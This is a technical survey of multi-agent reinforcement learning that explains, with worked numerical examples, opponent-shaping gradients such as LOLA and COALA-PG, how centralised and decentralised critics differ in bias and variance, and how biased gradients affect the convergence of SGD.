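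This requires memory of the previous round, because a player can make cooperation the better choice for its opponent only if its policy responds to what the opponent did. In the one-shot dilemma of the previous section, where both players cooperate half the time, the cross-derivative is −1, so the more one player cooperates, the more the other gains by defecting. With η = 0.5, the LOLA direction is −1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 × (−1) = −3.25, which pushes the player towards defection more strongly than its ordinary gradient does.

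These figures come from exact derivatives, which require both players' value functions. To estimate the cross-derivative from play, Foerster, Chen and colleagues multiply the opponent's return by both players' scores. Of these three factors, a player with own-trajectory feedback has only its own score, because the opponent's return is private and the opponent's score depends on actions and parameters the player cannot see. The estimate is also noisy. In the one-shot dilemma, the four possible outcomes give estimates of 12, −20, 0 and 4. Their mean is the correct −1, but their variance is 139, more than four times that of the player's estimate of its own gradient. LOLA players using derivatives sampled in batches of 4,000 still averaged −1.17 in the repeated dilemma.

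*COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA player assumes its opponent is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. LOLA's extra term can also be nonzero at a stable fixed point of ordinary learning, so it can push players away from a point where they would otherwise settle.

Later formulations change the mathematics more than the information they require. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the gradient into a direct term and a shaping term that works through some internal state of the opponent. In LOLA, this state is the opponent's parameters, but it can instead be the opponent's beliefs. Another recent method, Advantage Alignment, avoids cross-derivatives and instead modifies the player's advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the player's average. But the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed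 by Opponent Shaping* (2026) still contains the advantages of all the other players.

Researchers have also tried to avoid these requirements. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes methods that differentiate through the opponent's update, as LOLA does, from methods that learn from how the opponent responds over many episodes. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponents' parameters with models fitted to public observations. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats the other players' learning as part of the environment.

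### Reusing old data

Learning programs often store their past experience and train on it many times, a practice called experience replay. Stored data reflect the policies that produced them, so a learner has to weight each sample by how much more or less likely it would be under current policies. A player knows the old and new probabilities of its own actions. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that an independent learner also needs the corresponding ratio for the others:

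weight = π₋ᵢ,new(a₋ᵢ | s) / π₋ᵢ,old(a₋ᵢ | s)

The radio game from the first section, where the other device went from transmitting 30% of the time to 60%, illustrates the correction. Suppose a device has 100 trials from before the change. The other device transmitted in about 30 of them, which each get a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and stayed silent in the other 70, which each get a weight of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The weighted average is (−60 + 40)/100 = −0.2, which is the correct value for the new situation.

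To apply these weights, the device has to know whether the other device transmitted in each trial, how often the other transmitted at that time, and how often it transmits now. In this game, the device can infer the first of these from its own payoff.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues could use the ratio because they trained all the players together, as units in StarCraft, and recorded everybody's action probabilities when they collected the data. Even then, the ratio is only approximate when the state is hidden, because the others' past observations and actions also depend on their old policies. Players that learn separately usually have less information. The correction that Al-Shedivat and colleagues apply to old data uses only the player's own ratio, so it does not account for changes in the opponent. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*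 by Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), each player knows only its own ratio, but the players estimate the joint one by exchanging messages with their neighbours.

A player that does know the ratios still has a variance problem, because the weight is a product with one factor for each of the other players. Suppose ten other devices all went from transmitting 30% of the time to 60%. The average squared weight would be about 35, so 100 old rounds would carry roughly as much information as three new ones. Capping the weights reduces the variance but introduces bias. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that limits the others' combined ratio separately, so that their policy changes do not obscure the effect of the player's own.

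### The players' joint payoff

A player may also want to raise the total payoff of all the players, for instance because one company operates them. In the one-shot dilemma, the gradient of the player's own payoff with respect to its probability of cooperating is −1.5, so following it makes the player cooperate less. The other player's payoff rises at a rate of 3.5 as that probability increases, so the gradient of the joint payoff is −1.5 + 3.5 = +2, and following it makes the player cooperate more.

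A player can use the score-function estimator to estimate the gradient of the joint payoff by multiplying its own score by the sum of both payoffs. The sum is 6 after mutual cooperation, 5 if exactly one player defects and 2 after mutual defection. The four estimates are 12 for mutual cooperation, 10 if only the other player defects, −10 if only the first player defects, and −4 for mutual defection, which average 2. The player needs the other's rewards for this, but not its actions or parameters.

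If all players receive the same reward, as with the two players who control one robot, each player's own gradient is the joint gradient, and feedback from its own trajectory is enough. Otherwise, players have to share information about their rewards. Zhaikhan and colleagues have each player learn a critic from its own rewards and blend the critic's parameters with those of its neighbours' critics, so that all the critics come to estimate the group's average return.

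### Which errors shrink with more data

Some of the error in these gradients comes from having too few samples. In the dilemma, the average of a player's own-gradient estimates over a million rounds will typically be within 0.006 of −1.5.

The errors are more complicated for a player that has all the information it needs to look ahead. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) analyses methods that differentiate through another learner's update, including LOLA. These methods estimate the result of the update, then put that estimate into a second formula. If the second formula is not linear, errors in the first estimate do not average out. Suppose the opponent's next parameter is 1, the player's estimate of it is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, and the gradient depends on its square. The squares average 1.04, not 1. Averaging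 many such estimates would not remove the 0.04 error, but using more episodes for each estimate would reduce it. The paper proves an upper bound on this bias that falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so using a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound tenfold.

They also identify a bias that appears when the player looks two or more updates ahead. It arises because standard software differentiates a sampled gradient in a way that gives second derivatives that are wrong on average. Sampling more episodes does not remove the bias, but a better formula for the second derivatives reduces it.

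More rounds cannot make up for missing information, because the player's estimates average to a different quantity from the one it needs. After a million rounds of the dilemma, the player's estimate of −1.5 is still 3.5 away from the joint gradient. If payoffs in the x-times-y game were noisy, more rounds would only make player i more certain of +0.5, when the correct figure is −0.25. To close either gap, a player has to observe something new about the others, such as their rewards, their actions or how their behaviour changes after its own behaviour changes.

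## Can the missing term be recovered from a player's own record?

A player with only its own record cannot calculate the peer-learning term from the formula in the previous section, but it can sometimes recover the term's effect. If it sees the others' actions, it can fit a model of their policies and differentiate through the model. If it does not, it can treat many episodes, with the others' updates in between, as one long episode and credit its early actions with the returns that follow those updates. The second method needs no information about the others, but it requires a lot of play against learners that start over each time.

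### Fitting a model of the others

In a repeated dilemma, a policy that reacts only to the previous round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A player that sees its opponent's moves can estimate these by counting. If mutual cooperation has occurred 100 times and the opponent cooperated again 70 times, the estimate for that case is 0.70, with a typical error of about 0.05. If mutual defection has never occurred, the player has no evidence about how the opponent would respond to it. For policies too large to tabulate, such as neural networks, the player looks for the parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

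LOLA, which differentiates through one predicted step of the opponent's learning, has a version that uses estimates of the opponent's parameters instead of the true ones. Kim and colleagues adapted the idea to their method, which otherwise needs the other players' parameters during training. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their version with a fitted model earned more than a player that ignored peer learning, but less than one that knew the opponent's parameters. Errors in the fitted policy carry over into the predicted update.

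Even a perfect model of the opponent's current policy does not include the payoffs and learning rule that determine the opponent's next update. That update is also noisy if the opponent learns from few episodes. Kim and colleagues found that their method generally did worse with fewer episodes between updates, although it still did better than the alternatives they tested.

### The reciprocity gradient

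Lin and colleagues apply fitted models to games of reputation. Players meet in random pairs. One player, the donor, gives up an amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient gains ten times that amount. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, also between 0 and 1, which future partners can consult. A gift therefore benefits the donor only indirectly, through ratings and the decisions of third parties.

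For each opponent, the player fits one model of how much the opponent gives, depending on reputations, and another of how the opponent rates others. It can then estimate how a gift affects later gifts by multiplying the models' derivatives. Suppose that giving one more unit raises the recipient's rating of the player by 0.8, that the player's reputation is the average of four ratings, and that the next donor gives 0.9 more per unit of reputation. The next gift then rises by 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.18. If each unit received is worth 10, the increase is worth 1.8 to the player, more than the 1 it gave up. The reciprocity gradient adds up the effects of all such chains, including those that pass through several other players.

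Training alternates between real and simulated play. The player collects real episodes, fits its models and freezes them. It then replays the same sequence of meetings with the models replacing the opponents, and software differentiates its simulated return. The replay does not distort who meets whom, because the matching does not depend on any player's policy.

In the main test, the player faced two opponents, one whose generosity depended on its own and its partner's reputation, and one that never gave. Lin and colleagues measured results against a full-cooperation reference of 2.25 per interaction. Using the reciprocity gradient with models fitted to public observations, the player averaged 2.225, or 99% of the reference, over 20 training runs. With access to the opponents' true policies, it averaged 2.24. Three standard methods that learn from sampled returns reached 69–80%, and all settled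 on policies that ignored reputation. When no player could give to the same partner twice in an episode, the reciprocity gradient's result fell from 99% to 79%.

The opponents in these tests did not learn, so the peer-learning term was zero. The player recovered how they responded to its reputation, which is part of its ordinary gradient. The 99% is therefore weak evidence of how well a fitted model can predict another player's learning, and the results of Kim and colleagues are better evidence of that.

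Data coverage also mattered. In another test, the opponents approved of giving to players in good standing and of refusing players in bad standing, so the player had to learn to treat the two differently. A naive version, which kept refitting its models to data from its own current policy, learned this in 1 of 3 runs. Its data clustered around cooperative play and so included few bad reputations. A version that first played 100 episodes at random, fitted its models to those and then froze them succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. This comparison is weak evidence because Lin and colleagues also lengthened the training and added noise to the player's actions, and because the average payoffs of 2.81 and 2.56 differ by less than the typical spread between runs.

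With the frozen models, the player's simulated payoff also exceeded its real one by about 1.0 per interaction throughout training, although the models' predictions on a test grid were never off by more than 0.012. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to small errors that compound over about 50 interactions. The simulated gradient still led to better policies, but the simulated payoff was not a reliable measure of the player's performance.

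The method depends on public information. A recipient could work out a donor's gift from its own payoff, but it could not model the response to reputation if ratings were private. The row player in games G and H cannot fit a model of the column player because it learns only whether it won or lost.

Language models can also cooperate through public signals without computing any such gradient. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues in which self-interested language-model agents played repeated donation games and gossiped in ordinary language. The gossip sustained cooperation when each agent read the others' messages before acting. These agents had already learned social reasoning in earlier training, so the result does not show what a player can learn from payoffs alone.

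### Advantage alignment

Advantage alignment, which modifies the player's advantage, needs neither the others' parameters nor a prediction of their next update. In the form that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* uses, the new advantage of player i at step t is

A*ᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ,ₜ + βγ · Σⱼ ( Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ,ₖ ) · Aⱼ,ₜ

Here j runs over the other players, k runs over the steps before t, γ is the discount factor, and β sets how strongly the player tries to shape the others. The inner sum measures how well the player has done so far. The formula favours actions that benefit the others if the player has done well, and actions that hurt them if the player has done badly.

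If β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the player's advantage was +1 in each of the previous two rounds, the inner sum is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. An action with an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for its opponent then gets a new advantage of −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 2 ≈ 2.1, so the player will choose it more often. If both earlier advantages had been −1, the new one would be about −4.1 and the player would choose the action less often, so the rule resembles tit-for-tat.

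A player with own-trajectory feedback could not calculate the correction, because the others' advantages in this formula depend on their rewards, the state and everybody's actions. Players could calculate it in the paper's application, a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk, because every player there sees the full state. Advantage alignment produced the highest total wealth of the methods compared, while its players spent less on reducing climate risk.

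### Treating the others' learning as part of the game

A player that cannot see the others' actions can still see its own returns after the others update their policies. M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses these returns. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as a game played on top of the original one. Each move in the upper game is a choice of policy for the next episode, and the reward is the return from that episode. The others update their policies between moves, just as the state changes between moves in an ordinary game. If the others' learning rules stay the same, this is a problem for a single learner in a fixed environment.

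Meulemans and colleagues merge the two levels into one policy with a long memory. The policy chooses actions based on everything the player has observed since the start of a long episode, which consists of many ordinary episodes. Its parameters stay fixed during the long episode, and the player adapts by using its memory. The opponents are independent learners that update after every ordinary episode.

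The score-function argument from earlier in the report then applies to the long episode. The episode's probability contains the opponent's policy and the opponent's learning rule, which updates the opponent's parameters from the games just played. Neither factor contains the player's parameters, so both drop out when the player differentiates the logarithm of this probability.

The peer-learning term remains in the formula of Kim and colleagues because the opponent follows its exact expected gradient, which depends directly on the player's parameters. If the opponent learns from sampled games, the player affects it only through those games. The player's own scores already measure how its parameters change the probability of each game, so the player only has to multiply them by returns from far enough in the future.

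### How COALA-PG assigns credit

Learners usually update from a batch of games, because a single game is too noisy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore let the player and its opponent play B games in parallel in each ordinary episode. The opponent updates once from the whole batch. The gradient of the player's total return, averaged over the parallel games, is

∇V = E[ Σ_b Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜᵇ | hₜᵇ) · (1/B) · ( Nₜᵇ + Σ_b′ Lₜᵇ′ ) ]

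The resulting algorithm is called COALA-PG, for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients. In the formula, b and b′ index the parallel games, and t counts steps from the start of the long episode. The term ∇ log π(aₜᵇ | hₜᵇ) is the score of the player's action given its memory hₜᵇ. Nₜᵇ is the reward still to come in game b before the opponent's next update, and Lₜᵇ′ is the reward from parallel game b′ in all later episodes.

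Until the opponent updates, an action can affect only its own game, so its score multiplies only that game's remaining reward. After the update, the opponent plays every game with a new policy that the action may have influenced, so the action's score multiplies the later returns of the whole batch.

A small example shows why the weights matter. In the first episode, a player decides in each of 16 games whether to do its opponent a favour that lowers its own payoff by 1. The opponent then updates its probability of returning a favour to the share of the 16 games in which it received one. In the second and last episode, each returned favour adds 3 to the player's payoff. If the player does favours with probability p, it earns −p + 3p = 2p per game on average, so the true gradient is 2.

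One extra favour lowers the player's return by 1 in one game and raises the opponent's probability of doing a favour by 1/16. This adds 3/16 to the player's expected return in each of the 16 later games, or 3 in total. Averaged over the batch, the player loses 1/16 and gains 3/16, a net gain of 2/16. COALA-PG sums this net gain over the 16 games in which the player could have done a favour, which gives 2. If it averaged over them instead, the gradient would shrink towards zero as the batch grew.

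Meulemans and colleagues compare their formula with two others. One is the M-FOS update, which they reconstructed from its published code and which does not divide the current episode's reward by B. The other treats each game as if the opponent learned from that game alone. The table shows each method's average estimate in the example.

| Games per update | COALA-PG | M-FOS weighting | Each game on its own |
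|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2 | −13 | −0.81 |

With 16 games per update, both alternatives give estimates with the wrong sign, so the player would learn to stop doing favours. One estimate is always B times the other here, so they push the player in the same direction. This fits the experiments, in which the two methods performed identically in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

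The player needs only its own actions, memory and rewards for all this. But it also has to know which of its games the opponent used for the same update, because the sum includes the later returns of all those games.

### Bias from predicted updates

Liu and colleagues found a bias in predicted updates, which gave 1.04 instead of 1 in the previous section's example. This bias is an error only if the opponent follows its exact gradient. If the opponent itself learns from sampled games, its parameter may end up at 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half, and then 1.04 is the correct average of the squares. COALA-PG uses returns from play against the opponent's actual new policy, so it is unbiased for such an opponent.

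Liu and colleagues show that the second bias they identify, which comes from errors in second derivatives, grows with (K − 1)·Δᴷ⁻¹, where K is the number of updates and Δ is the error in the second derivatives. This factor is zero for one update, so the original LOLA, which uses one, avoids this bias. If Δ is 2, the factor is 2 for two updates and 8 for three.

They propose reusing old games to reduce the noise in the predicted update and using a better estimator for the second derivatives. In tests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and eight Atari games, these corrections reduced the bias and raised the rewards. But reusing old games requires the opponent's action probabilities, which a player with only its own record does not have.

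Meulemans and colleagues note that differentiating through an accurate model of the opponent's learning gives more detailed information than returns do, but that an inaccurate model can do harm. Their method can estimate a gradient similar to LOLA's without second derivatives if the player forgets earlier episodes and the simulated learners start from its opponents' current parameters.

### What COALA-PG players learned

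Meulemans and colleagues tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector earned 2 while the other player lost 1. Each long episode consisted of 20 ordinary episodes of ten rounds, and the opponents' updates used data from 16 parallel games. COALA-PG players learned to extort independent learners. Early in the long episode they steered their opponents towards cooperating, and towards the end they exploited them. M-FOS players defected from the start and earned less.

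The COALA-PG players cooperated with one another when they trained in a mixed group, in which three opponents in four were independent learners and the rest were other COALA-PG players. They still extorted the independent learners. They had to infer which kind of opponent they faced from its behaviour. M-FOS players trained in the same way all ended up defecting. When Meulemans and colleagues instead trained a COALA-PG player alongside an M-FOS player, the two averaged 0.850 and 0.853, close to the score of 1 for full cooperation.

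A version of the game with exact gradients helps to explain this. Training against learners moves a player away from constant defection, because rewarding a learner for cooperating raises the player's own return. Training against another COALA-PG player moves it away from extortion, because that opponent does not change its parameters in response. Together, the two kinds of training lead to cooperation. With exact gradients, LOLA players who look many updates ahead also get low returns against each other, because both attempt extortion.

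The second test was a two-player game on a grid of 20 squares. Players earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. A player can also "zap" the other, which usually freezes it for five steps. Independent learners cleaned more, zapped less and earned more against COALA-PG players than against players trained with the other methods. COALA-PG players also shared the cleaning more evenly among themselves and earned more than the players they were compared with.

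The other players' actions weren't really hidden in either test. In the dilemma, each player remembered both players' moves, and could have deduced its opponent's moves anyway because the four payoffs all differ. In the grid game, the players saw the whole grid. COALA-PG's gradient would remain unbiased if the player observed only its own actions and payoffs, but the player would have less information for deciding how to treat its opponent. These experiments don't show how much performance would suffer in a game such as G or H.

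### The cost of long episodes

Credit that arrives many episodes later is noisy. In the favour example with 16 games, if the player does favours half the time, the COALA-PG estimate has a mean of 2 and a variance of about 162, so the player would need about 650 batches to bring the estimate's typical error down to 0.5. Subtracting 1.5, the average return in the second episode, from each later return leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance to about 24, so about 100 batches are enough. Meulemans and colleagues call the variance of the plain estimator prohibitively large, and they subtract a learned estimate of the return in a similar way.

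Their players still needed a lot of training. In the dilemma, each of the 3,000 training updates used 128 opponents, 16 parallel games and 200 rounds per long episode. That comes to about 1.2 billion rounds for one player. The grid game took about 315 billion steps by the same calculation. Learners in the grid game took so long to become competent that, in the mixed group, Meulemans and colleagues started them as copies of the trained players and shortened the long episode from 100 ordinary episodes to five.

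Each long episode also needs opponents that start learning from scratch, so the training procedure discards what they learned in the previous one. This is easy in a simulation, but a firm in a real market cannot make its rivals forget the past year. It could train against simulated rivals, but then it would need a model of how they learn.

The opponents' learning rule must also stay the same. Suppose the opponent in the favour example changes its rule and returns only one favour for every five it receives. The true gradient becomes −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, and a player trained against the old rule will keep doing favours at a loss until it has gathered new data.

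The problem is worst when every player uses COALA-PG. They all keep parameters fixed during a long episode and update only afterwards, so no player's returns within the episode reflect another player's update. Meulemans and colleagues found that a group of only such players could not escape mutual defection. The gradient again left out the effect of one player's behaviour on the others' learning, which now took place between long episodes.

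## Does a critic that sees more give a better gradient?

COALA-PG players make their gradient estimates less noisy by subtracting a learned estimate of the return, called a critic. Once deployed, a player acts on its policy alone, so its critic can use information that is available only during training, such as the true state or everybody's actions. Researchers call this approach centralised training for decentralised execution, and *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes it as by far the most popular form of multi-agent reinforcement learning. It requires a training phase, usually in a simulator, where the extra information is available.

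Most of the theory covers players who share one reward but each see only part of the state.

### Four kinds of critic

Let hᵢ be player i's history of observations and actions, h all players' histories, s the true state, and a the joint action.

| Critic | Value | Expected return, given |
|---|---|---|
| Own-history | Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) | the player's own history and action |
| All-history | Q(h, a) | everybody's histories and actions |
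| State | Q(s, a) | the true state and everybody's actions |
| History-and-state | Q(h, s, a) | everybody's histories and actions, and the true state |

The player estimates its gradient by multiplying the critic's value by the score of its own action, just as REINFORCE multiplies the return by that score. All four critics evaluate the players' current policies, in which each player acts on its own history. So even an all-history critic does not estimate the return the players could get by pooling their information.

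### The same gradient on average

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2023), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that own-history and all-history critics give the same expected gradient. They assume that the critics are exact and that the data come from the current policies. The proof rests on one identity:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The own-history value is the all-history value averaged over whatever the others may have seen and done. The player's score depends only on hᵢ and aᵢ, so it is the same in all the cases being averaged. An own-history critic does this averaging before the player multiplies by the score, whereas with an all-history critic it happens afterwards, over many episodes. Neither critic supplies the peer-learning term, because both hold the others' policies fixed.

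The Climb Game shows what this means for cooperation. Both players receive the payoff in the table.

| | Player 1 picks A | Player 1 picks B | Player 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 2 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 2 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both players start by choosing at random, player 1 earns on average −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so it starts choosing C more often. C also has the highest average for player 2. An all-history critic quickly learns that A is worth 11 if both players choose it. But when player 1 picks A, player 2 picks A only a third of the time and B another third, so the critic's values for A still average −6.3. In 50 runs with each critic, Lyu and colleagues found that both players ended up choosing C, for a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always learned to choose A for both players,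 for a reward of 11.

### More information, more variance

The two critics differ in variance. Lyu and colleagues prove that the all-history critic's gradient estimate varies at least as much as the own-history critic's. For a single parameter, the difference is

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · score² ]

This is zero only if the others' histories and actions make no difference to the critic's value wherever the score is nonzero.

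*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect with a thought experiment. Two players each see their own random bit and then choose 0 or 1. A player earns r if its choice matches the other's bit and −r otherwise. Neither player sees the other's bit, so each choice is worth 0 on average, and an own-history critic always returns 0. An all-history critic has the other player's bit as an input, so it returns r half the time and −r the other half, with a variance of r².

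If the player makes each choice half the time, its scores are 2 and −2. With the all-history critic, its gradient estimates are 2r and −2r, with a variance of 4r², although the true gradient is zero. With r = 10, it would need 40,000 rounds to reduce the typical error to 0.1. With the own-history critic, it gets the correct estimate of zero from a single round.

This may seem to contradict the one-shot prisoner's dilemma earlier in the report, where seeing the other player's action cut the variance from 32.75 to 0.25. But the less informed player there had no critic and used its raw payoff. The comparison changes if both players have exact critics:

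| Estimate in the one-shot dilemma | Variance |
|---|---|
| Raw payoff | 32.75 |
| Critic on both actions | 32.75 |
| Own-history critic | 20.25 |
| Critic on both actions, minus a baseline | 0.25 |
| Own-history critic, minus a baseline | 0 |

The baseline is the critic's average value over the player's own possible actions, and subtracting it leaves the estimate's mean unchanged. COMA, an early method with a centralised critic, subtracts such a baseline while holding the others' actions fixed, which gives the 0.25. The own-history critic values cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3, so its baseline is 2.25. The player's estimate is 2 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −1.5 after cooperating and −2 × (3 − 2.25) = −1.5 after defecting. Both equal the true gradient, but only because the player chooses each action half the time.

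### The tiger behind the door

A critic that uses only the state can be wrong on average. In the Dec-Tiger problem, a standard test, two players face two doors, with a tiger behind one of them at random. At each step, a player can listen or open a door. Listening gives the player a private sound that indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The game ends as soon as anybody opens a door. The players share these payoffs:

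| What the players do | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Players do better in this game if they listen before opening a door. If they agree on a door and open it immediately, they average −15. In a three-step game, both can listen twice, and then each opens a door only if its own two sounds agreed, and otherwise listens again. With this strategy they average about 5.2.

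A state critic's only input describing the situation is the tiger's position. In a common form of training, a player judges an action by its reward, plus the critic's value of the next state, minus the critic's value of the current state. Listening does not move the tiger, so the two values cancel. Every joint listen therefore scores −2, the penalty for listening, whatever the players hear, and gets no credit for the information it provides.

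An all-history critic's values do change with what the players hear. Suppose both players listen twice, and then each opens the door where it heard the tiger less often, choosing at random if it heard the tiger once on each side. The value at the start is −16.175. After the first listen, it rises to about −1.0 if both players heard the tiger on the same side, because they will probably open the same safe door, and falls to about −52.7 if they heard it on different sides.

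For the same policy, Lyu and colleagues calculate that a state critic values listening at −18.175 wherever the tiger is, which is 2 below the true value at the start. The state does not include how often the players have listened, so the critic's value is computed as if each future step were a listen with probability 2/3, the proportion of listens in a game. That implies three listens on average instead of two, and the extra one lowers the value by 2.

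The error is much larger once the players have useful information. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9, but the state critic's value is still −18.175. Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for the true value, which leaves out the cost of the extra listen. More data would not correct the error, because −18.175 exactly solves the state critic's equation.

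In general, a state critic's gradient is unbiased if its values average to the all-history value over the states possible given the players' histories. This condition can fail when two histories imply the same probabilities for the state but lead the players to act differently. *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) first proved that bias is possible in games of limited length, and the later paper extends the proof to games without a fixed end.

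Amato argues that players trained with a state critic on Dec-Tiger would learn to open a door without listening. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, players did learn to open an agreed door without listening, but they had an all-history critic, so a state critic's bias cannot explain it. Lyu and colleagues attribute it to variance, which made the players' policies change too erratically for them to open the same door reliably after listening, so they settled for the safer option of always opening the agreed door. Players with own-history critics did better.

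Even when a state critic is unbiased, its gradient estimate has at least as much variance as the all-history critic's. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who serves tea or coffee without knowing which the customer prefers, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If the two preferences are equally likely, the barista's expected reward for serving tea is 0. A state critic has the customer's preference as an input, so it values tea at 1 or −1, with a variance of 1.

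A history-and-state critic avoids the bias because its values, averaged over the possible states, equal the all-history value. But its gradient estimate has the highest variance of the three unbiased kinds, followed by the all-history critic's and then the own-history critic's.

### Critics that are still learning

These theorems assume exact critics, but in practice the critic learns while the policies change. A better-informed critic can be easier to learn. In another game from Lyu and colleagues, one player chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Both receive a reward of 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 otherwise. An all-history critic can learn these four rewards from one try of each combination, and they never change. An own-history critic sees cereal give 3 or 0, apparently at random. If the other player chooses milk half the time, the right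 value for cereal is 1.5. If the other player then starts choosing milk 90% of the time, the right value becomes 2.7, and the critic's estimate is wrong until it learns the new value.

In longer games, an all-history critic also goes out of date as the players' policies change, because future returns depend on those policies. But Lyu and colleagues expect its training to be more stable, at least with a moderate number of players. However, its inputs grow with the number of players, while an own-history critic's inputs can stay the same size. The choice is therefore between more bias from a poorly learned own-history critic and more variance from a better informed all-history critic.

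The benchmark results from 2021 to 2023 fit this trade-off. Own-history and all-history critics performed about equally well on most tasks, including several StarCraft battles. All-history critics were less stable on Dec-Tiger, a maze-cleaning task and some navigation tasks. In a game where players chase a moving target, all-history critics did worse than own-history critics when the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12.

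State critics did best overall on the StarCraft battles in a comparison using COMA. Lyu and colleagues explain that state critics have little bias there because units see everything within a certain range, and what happens further away rarely matters to their decisions. In a box-pushing game, the bias helped. Players with either kind of history critic learned to go to a nearby target worth 10, while players with a state critic reached the distant one worth 100. History-and-state critics usually did best on the more complicated or less observable tasks, despite their higher variance. Lyu and colleagues recommend them as the default for an unfamiliar task, and own-history critics if there is no simulator for centralised training.

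Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, give a theoretical reason why the true state can help a critic learn. They study a single player with a limited memory, such as its last few observations. Different situations can leave the player with the same memory, which is called aliasing. A critic that uses only this memory learns by moving its value for the current memory towards the next reward plus its value for the next memory. Because the memory does not determine the probabilities of what comes next, the critic can settle on wrong values, much as the state critic does on Dec-Tiger.

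The memory and the state together determine those probabilities, so a critic with both inputs does not have this problem. Lambrechts and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error after a limited amount of training, and the terms caused by aliasing disappear when the critic also has the state. This supports history-and-state critics but not critics that see only the state. The result covers one player and critics that are linear in their inputs, and comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that one method learns faster. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), later work extends the approach to critics that have only some additional information about the state.

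### Independent and centralised training in 2026

Recent comparisons often use PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. In the multi-agent version, MAPPO, the players share a critic that uses global information, while in independent PPO each player's critic uses only that player's information. But independent PPO usually trains one network on all the players' data, so Amato counts it as centralised training. Its results may overstate how well players would learn from only their own records.

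Neither kind of critic consistently performs better. In the battle simulator described in *TABX* (2026), both performed well in most scenarios, but independent PPO beat MAPPO in three of them. In the board game described in *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), MAPPO learned faster than independent learners and earned more in the long run.

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) compares learned policies with a near-optimal plan for a single controller. Four players each inspect and repair one component of a system. When the system needs all four components to work, the learned policies cost on average 0.3% more than the plan. When any one component is enough, the players have to coordinate on which one to maintain, and the learned policies cost on average 10.3%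 more.

These averages include methods with centralised training as well as independent ones, so they do not measure the loss from independent training alone. In the hardest case, the best policy came from a method with a centralised critic, but its cost was still 6.3% higher than the plan's, so the extra information during training did not eliminate the loss from acting separately.

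## How much gradient error can convergence survive?

A learner that updates its policy with noisy gradient estimates can still reach its goal if its steps are small enough. A constant bias in the estimates keeps it some distance from that goal, however long it learns.

### Separating bias from noise

Suppose a learner tries to raise a function F by stepping repeatedly in the direction of an estimated gradient g. The estimate has three parts:

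g = ∇F + b + n

The bias b is the average error, and the noise n averages zero. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, bound how close such a learner gets to a point where the true gradient ∇F is zero. Their argument needs F to be smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. F then falls below its tangent by at most L/2 times the squared distance, so after a step of size s

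F(x + s·g) ≥ F(x) + s·∇F·g − (L/2)·s²·|g|²

Let v be the variance of the noise. Averaged over the noise, g is ∇F + b and |g|² is |∇F + b|² + v. If s is at most 1/L, then L·s² is at most s, and the average gain from one step is at least

s·∇F·(∇F + b) − (s/2)·|∇F + b|² − (L/2)·s²·v

The products of ∇F and b cancel when the brackets are multiplied out, which leaves

average gain ≥ (s/2)·|∇F|² − (s/2)·|b|² − (L/2)·s²·v

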